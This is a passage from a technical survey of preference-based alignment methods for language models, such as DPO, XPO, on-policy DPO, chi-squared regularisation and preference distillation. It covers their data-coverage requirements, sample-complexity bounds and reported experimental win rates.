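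Initially, only Llama did better with its own responses, and it was also the only model whose responses PairRM usually preferred. After training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr also did better with its own responses, which raised its win rate to 33.3% in a second round, compared with 23.8% for more UltraFeedback data. This fits the idea that the data need to contain responses worth learning from, although imitation of better models would produce the same pattern.

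Response quality alone doesn't explain the results. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs of Llama responses, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and its win rate reached only 13.5%. One possible reason is that comparing two Llama responses gives little evidence of how much better either is than a typical Zephyr response, and coverage of the comparator requires that evidence too. After a first round of training on UltraFeedback, the same Llama data was much more useful, raising Zephyr's win rate from 20.8% to 29.3%.

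Li and Khashabi ran a similar comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a different reward model as the labeller. Overall win rates were almost equal, at 27.9% with UltraFeedback's responses and 27.3% with the model's own. The model's own responses gave win rates 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. These differences are probably noisy, because each category is only part of the benchmark. An equal mixture of the two sources reached 29.4% with the same number of pairs. The contrast with Sun and colleagues' result for Llama could come from the newer model, the different labeller or the way the responses were sampled.

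More variety did not help when it lowered quality. Li and Khashabi sampled the model's own responses at higher temperatures, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%, and prompting the model for different answers reduced it to 21.4%. These changes may spread the data over more responses without covering more good ones.

They also trained on subsets of UltraFeedback, and selecting the pairs with the highest total reward generally worked better than selecting those most probable under the starting model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise found that results improved steadily with the quality of the preferred responses, while the quality of the rejected ones had no consistent effect. These findings are consistent with single-policy concentrability, which requires the data to cover good responses but not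 every bad one. They are equally consistent with DPO imitating the preferred responses, and the same paper shows that DPO approximates ordinary fine-tuning when the preferred responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) used 20% of UltraFeedback to restrict coverage, then ran three rounds of training with new responses. Online DPO reached a win rate of 28.2%, and a method that rewards exploration reached 31.8%. If the 20% was a random sample, however, it reduced the number of comparisons without changing the coverage coefficient. Testing coverage would require removing particular kinds of response while keeping the number of pairs fixed.

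Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the same preference pair can help one model and harm another. When they selected pairs for each model separately, training on 50% to 64% of the data raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it. Sample size can't explain this gain, because the bounds get worse with fewer comparisons. The selection must have improved the mix of responses or removed misleading labels, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

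## Other targets and fresh data

If the dataset does not cover a good policy, researchers can judge the learned policy against an easier target or collect new data. The first approach usually keeps a penalty in the score for moving away from π_ref, and the second needs a person or a trained model to label responses during training.

### Keeping the penalty in the score

Zhao and colleagues prove the fast 1/n rate on the KL-regularised objective, where the comparator is π_β. Earlier proofs of this rate needed all-policy concentrability, but theirs needs coverage only of π_β.

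Let g be a fitted reward and π_g the best regularised policy for it. The curvature of the objective makes the shortfall quadratic in the reward error:

shortfall of π_g ≤ (1/β) · E[ (g − r*)² ],

where the average runs over responses from a policy somewhere between π_β and π_g. This intermediate policy depends on the errors in g, so nobody knows in advance whether the data cover it.

Pessimism solves this problem. The method fits numerical rewards between 0 and 1 by least squares, then lowers each response's reward enough that, with high probability, no response is overrated. Moving from π_β towards π_g now takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors, so the average squared error is largest under π_β, and only π_β needs coverage.

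For example, suppose β = 0.1 and π_β gives a response one time in a thousand. If g overrates this response by 1 and is otherwise correct, π_g gives it 96% of the time and the shortfall is 0.64. If g instead underrates it by 1, π_g almost never gives it and the shortfall is only 0.0001.

The method needs on the order of D² · log N/(βε) records for an error of ε, where N is the covering number of the reward class. D² is the average of a ratio over responses from π_β. The ratio is the squared difference between two candidate rewards on a response, divided by their mean squared difference on the data, for whichever pair of rewards makes it largest. Because the pessimism applies to every response separately, D² can be much larger than C^π. If the class contains every possible reward and there is one prompt, even π_ref has a D² equal to the number of responses, although its C^π is 1. With linear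 rewards, the D² of π_ref is the number of features.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the dependence on coverage is necessary. For β below about 0.36 and any C between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), there is a problem where no density ratio of π_β exceeds C, yet every method needs on the order of

C · log N · min( 1/(βε), 1/ε² )

records. Earlier lower bounds did not multiply C by the 1/(βε) term. The upper and lower bounds still don't match exactly, because one contains D² and the other the largest density ratio. The fast rate also helps only when ε is smaller than β. With β = 0.1, C = 10, ε = 0.01 and a logarithm of 16.8, the expression gives 168,000 records, compared with 1.68 million at the slow rate.

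### A penalty that removes the coverage condition

The result is stronger for penalties β · E_ref[f(π/π_ref)] where f is strongly convex, so that its second derivative is always at least some α > 0. The second derivative is always 1 for the χ²-divergence, but for the KL divergence it is 1/z at a ratio z, so the KL penalty does little to stop a high ratio from rising further. With a strongly convex f, Zhao and colleagues need only about log N/(αβε) records, without pessimism or any coverage coefficient, and they prove a matching lower bound.

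The χ² penalty shows how this is possible. As long as no probability reaches zero, the best policy's density ratio is 1 plus the centred reward divided by β. An error in the reward of a rare response therefore changes that response's probability very little, and the shortfall is exactly

(variance of the reward error under π_ref) / (2β).

The data directly control this variance. If all responses are equally good but the fitted reward overrates a one-in-a-million response by 1, the shortfall at β = 0.05 is 0.00001 with the χ² penalty and 0.69 with the KL penalty.

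However, a small shortfall on this objective does not guarantee a high reward. Suppose that π_ref gives the only good response one time in a million, and that this response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. At β = 0.1, the target policy gives the good response about 2% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.001% under the χ² penalty, so even a method that finds the target exactly has an expected reward close to 0.

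To compare π̂ with an arbitrary policy π on reward alone, we have to add back the penalty that π would pay:

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ β · (C^π − 1)/2 + (shortfall of π̂ on the χ²-regularised objective).

The last term is of order log N/(βn). The best choice of β then gives an error of order √((C^π − 1) · log N/n), which again has the slow rate and depends on single-policy concentrability. The regularised target avoids the coverage condition only because it makes little use of responses that are rare in the data.

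Zhao and colleagues checked the rates on small bandit problems and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They compared data from a policy that chose uniformly among actions with data from one that favoured a single action. With the KL penalty, the two sources gave clearly different errors until the sample was large. The difference vanished sooner with the χ² penalty. Their analysis extends to Bradley–Terry comparisons, with a version of D² for pairs.

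### A benchmark defined by the loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, choose a target that depends on the training loss. They study methods that apply some loss to the difference

v = log[ π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ] − log[ π(y′|x)/μ(y′|x) ],

where μ is a base policy, usually π_ref. DPO uses the logistic loss. A related method, IPO, uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

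Their benchmark is the policy whose v minimises the expected loss on every possible pair at once. This target is weaker than the minimax winner, which Swamy and others had shown this family of methods cannot attain in general. For DPO with Bradley–Terry labels, the benchmark is π_β.

The definition restricts the labels even though it does not mention a reward, because a benchmark policy must exist, and the restriction depends on the loss. The squared loss makes v proportional to 2P − 1, where P is the probability that y wins. Suppose that three responses follow Bradley–Terry with successive reward gaps of 1. The preference probability is then 73% for each adjacent pair and 88% for the outer pair, so 2P − 1 is 0.46 for each adjacent pair and 0.76 for the outer pair. Log-ratio differences have to add up, but 0.46 + 0.46 is 0.92, not 0.76, so no policy is the benchmark. Cyclic preferences have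 no benchmark under either loss.

If a policy's expected loss is within ε of the benchmark's, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the benchmark to that policy is at most

√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + e^M · Cε/(2c).

Here C is a coverage coefficient that bounds, for any policy in the class, how much larger the squared error in centred log-probabilities can be under the benchmark than under the data. The constant c measures the curvature of the loss, and M/4 is the largest absolute value of any log-probability.

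The theorem requires coverage only of its benchmark, π_β, but it is consistent with DPO's failures under single-policy concentrability. Those failures were relative to a comparator that the data cover well, whereas the data may cover π_β poorly. In the four-action problem with n = 10 and β = 0.2, π_β takes one of the two rare actions 54% of the time, while π_ref does so 10% of the time, so C is about 5. The theorem does not guarantee matching the safe action, which the data cover well.

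With 10^470 possible responses, e^M is at least 10^1,880, so the bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for language models.

The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss curves less as the implicit reward gap grows. Its second derivative is 0.25 when the gap is zero, 0.007 when it is 5 and 0.00005 when it is 10, so a small excess loss can accompany a large error in the policy when the gaps are large.

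In a small summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO's squared loss outperformed DPO's logistic loss. Replacing π_ref with a uniform base policy made the results slightly but consistently worse. Both findings agree with the theory, though curvature may not be the only reason the squared loss did better. With one label per pair, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, whereas the squared loss is minimised at a finite gap. The uniform base policy probably did worse because it gave a worse target, as changing the base policy μ also changes the benchmark.

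### Learning a target distribution

*Beyond RLHF* goes further and defines the goal without a reward. It assumes that an ideal language model π_T exists and that people's preferences follow

P(a ≻ b) = π_T(a)^γ / ( π_T(a)^γ + π_T(b)^γ ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward γ log π_T. At γ = 0.5, for example, a 73% preference for a over b means that the ideal model generates a about 7.4 times as often.

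The paper objects to the usual goal because, even with unlimited data, RLHF with a fixed β remains tied to π_ref. If β shrinks to zero, the policy becomes deterministic, which is undesirable for a language model. If the goal is instead a target distribution, a learned policy can converge to it.

The simplest method fits the policy by maximum likelihood, which amounts to using the DPO loss without π_ref. If the class Π contains π_T, the KL divergence from π_T to the learned policy is of order

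(C_Π/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The generalised coverage coefficient, C_Π, has the same form as the C of Agarwal and colleagues. It compares errors under π_T with errors under whichever model generated the responses. The proof partly follows theirs, but a sharper approximation gives a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n. The hidden constants still grow exponentially with the range of the log-probabilities.

Another method in the paper fits a reward model and then minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the distribution that the reward model implies. This is RLHF with an additional entropy bonus. Its bound needs coverage only for the reward class, which may be much smaller than the policy class. The paper offers this as an explanation for why RLHF often outperforms DPO. The table gives win rates (%) against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, averaged over three runs.

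| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 55.6 |
| Maximum likelihood | 49.1 | 59.0 |
| RLHF | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| RLHF with entropy bonus | 73.0 | 84.0 |

The trained versions of both new methods also penalise divergence from π_ref, which the theorems leave out. This penalty matters because the paper's assumption gives equally popular responses equal probability under π_T, so the number of responses of each kind affects what the ideal model writes. If strings of gibberish outnumber sensible answers by 10^400 to one and γ = 0.1, the ideal model writes mostly gibberish unless the reward gap exceeds 92. DPO's target avoids this problem because π_ref gives gibberish very little probability. The distribution view removes the need to justify maximising a reward, but its assumption about the ideal model's probabilities is hard to believe without a reference policy.

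### Exploring beyond the reference policy

An easier target does not reveal good responses that the data lack. New labels can, if the policy generates such responses during training. (HyPO also generates fresh responses, but it uses them without labels.)

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling from the current policy is not always enough. Its counterexample has two responses, and π_ref rarely gives the better one. Online DPO draws both responses in every pair from the current policy and, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds, which is about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

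Their method, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to DPO. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, obtains a label, and adds the pair to the dataset. It then minimises

(DPO loss on all pairs so far) + α · Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the sum runs over the responses ỹ that came from π_ref. The second term encourages the policy to make those responses less likely. DPO plus fine-tuning, the pessimistic method of Liu and colleagues, has a similar term with the opposite sign.

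The pessimistic term favours rewards that give the best policy only a small lead over the baseline responses. XPO reverses the term to favour a large lead, so among the rewards that fit the data, it favours one under which a better response exists. The policy does well if that response exists, and otherwise the next labels help to correct the mistake.

XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by π_ref with coverability:

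C_cov = the smallest value, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) for any policy in the class.

The method does not need to know the best μ. A class with two policies has a C_cov of at most 2, because μ can be their average, even if π_ref almost never gives the responses they favour. After T rounds with one label each, the best policy's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is of order

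(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ)/T ),

ignoring a further logarithm of T. Here V limits the implicit rewards and R is the largest true reward. The bound has no factor of e^(1/β), so β can be small enough to make the result meaningful for reward without the penalty.

Xie and colleagues still assume Bradley–Terry labels and a policy class that contains π_β. XPO assumes less about π_ref, but it needs a labeller in every round and some way to identify the best round. Its loss is also not convex, and they expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. Coverability can also fail. If, for each of the 10^470 possible responses, the class contains a policy that always gives that response, C_cov is 10^470.

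### How one round improves the next

On-policy training can also help without an exploration bonus. Kim and colleagues analyse a version of DPO that, in each round, draws n new pairs from the current policy, has them labelled, and refits the policy with π_ref as the fixed reference. They consider policies whose log-ratios to π_ref are linear in known features and assume π_β is one of them.

Let r be the distance between the current parameters and those of π_β. The squared distance after the next round is at most about

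A · C(r)/n,

where A collects the other factors and C(r) is the worst coverage of π_β by any policy within distance r. C(r) never exceeds e^(2r), so a policy closer to the target has a smaller limit on its coverage coefficient. A batch from that policy is then more informative, which brings the next policy closer still.

As an illustration, suppose that C(r) equals e^(2r), the initial distance is 5, and n is 10,000 times A.

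| Round | Coverage coefficient | Distance after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 19.5 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.010 |

If all three batches came from π_ref instead, the same formula would give a distance of 0.86. Reducing it to 0.010 would take about 7,000 times as many labels.

In the theorem, the distance shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until the size of one batch limits the accuracy. Ignoring some factors, a distance of ε takes

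R²/ε² + C · log(R/ε)

labels in total, where R is now the radius of the parameter set and C = C(R). Their lower bound for offline methods amounts to C/ε² labels. On-policy training still has a 1/ε² term, but coverage no longer multiplies it.

The first batch must still contain about C labels. On-policy sampling therefore doesn't help with good responses that π_ref almost never gives, which agrees with XPO's counterexample. The theorem also assumes an accurate labeller and enough variety in the target policy's responses to identify every parameter.

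The analysis suggests using large batches at the beginning of training, when coverage is the main obstacle, and at the end, when the main obstacle is the required precision. In the illustration, the batch needed to reduce the distance by a fixed factor is proportional to e^(2r)/r², which is 881 at r = 5, 7 at r = 1 and 122 at r = 0.1.

Kim and colleagues also propose a two-round method that avoids the coverage coefficient. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed design, which selects prompts and responses that are informative about every feature. With d features, about dR²/ε² labels are then enough. But the features must be known, computing the design requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, and labellers may have to judge responses that no reasonable model would produce.

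On summaries of Reddit posts, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data stopped improving early and then declined. The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to label the responses. Before this training, Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0%. "Preference distillation" fits the policy to the reward model's preference probabilities instead of its choices.

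| Method | Off-policy, three epochs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 |

These results fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of coverage. In the summarisation experiment, every on-policy round added newly labelled pairs, while the offline run reused the first batch, so the on-policy model also had about five times as many labels. A fairer test would give the offline run the same number of labelled pairs, all from the starting model.

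### Imitating iterative training without new responses

New labels from a trained model contain no new human judgements, but iterative training with them can still help. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) found this in a controlled experiment in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth to label a public dialogue dataset, and trained two Pythia models with offline DPO and with iterative DPO. The iterative version first fitted a preference model to the same comparisons, then used it to label new responses over three rounds. It consistently won more often than offline DPO.

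Their proposed explanation is that the explicit preference model learns more from the comparisons than DPO's implicit reward does. The preference model started from the same fine-tuned model and added only an output layer for the reward, yet its probabilities were closer to the true ones and it was more accurate on generated responses. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a reward model has an easier task than a next-token policy.

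Zhang and colleagues' offline method, DP3O, uses the preference model without new responses. It trains the policy on the original pairs with a mixture of the recorded labels and the preference model's probabilities. Unlike a single recorded label, a probability also limits how far the policy separates the two responses. They report that DP3O performs about as well as iterative DPO and reduces training time by about 42%.

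DP3O removes the need for fresh responses, but it adds the assumption that the preference model is accurate, and its theoretical advantage over DPO depends on this. It also does not widen coverage, because the policy still trains only on responses in the dataset. Better labels cannot help if the dataset contains neither good responses nor anything informative about them.

Kim and colleagues combine distillation with fresh responses. Fitting a reward model's scores avoids the randomness of individual preference labels, so the error in their theorem shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n until it reaches the reward model's own error. They warn against replacing the reference policy in every round without adjusting the rewards, because the repeated updates push the policy towards always giving the highest-scoring response. In their chat experiment, an unadjusted method peaked at 43.8% in the third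 round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while an adjusted version rose to 44.1%. The gap is small but in the predicted direction.

### Choosing among samples

Another approach leaves the model unchanged, generates several responses to each prompt and selects one. Most theory of this approach assumes that an approximate reward model is given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when data alone are enough to learn to select good responses.

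In this setting, every response is either good or bad, and the training data contain k labelled responses from π_ref to each prompt. These labels are more informative than a comparison, which does not show whether both responses are bad. When a new prompt arrives, the learner receives k fresh responses from π_ref and must pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

They assume that π_ref gives a good response with probability at least γ on almost every prompt. About log(1/ε)/γ samples then contain at least one good response with probability 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, this is about 23 samples if γ = 0.2 and 4,600 if γ = 0.001. The assumption is single-policy concentrability for π_ref conditioned on giving a good response, with a bound of 1/γ on almost every prompt instead of on average.

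The class of possible rewards determines whether the learner can recognise the good response. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of this class as the largest number of response pairs, each with one good and one bad response, for which the class allows every combination of winners. They prove that learning is possible if and only if this dimension is finite. The learner trains a model to compare two responses, then runs a tournament among the candidates.

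For example, suppose a response is good exactly when its length is at most some unknown limit. A longer response can never be good when a shorter one is bad, so the alignment dimension is zero. The learner can always choose the shortest candidate without any training data or knowledge of the limit. If every reward function is possible and there are infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite and no amount of data is enough.

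This approach does not require the Bradley–Terry model or policy realisability, because no policy has to represent the target. It still requires reward realisability, meaning that the true reward must belong to the reward class. The theory also assumes that the labels contain no errors. Every answer requires generating and comparing k responses, so a model that rarely writes good ones needs a lot of computation.
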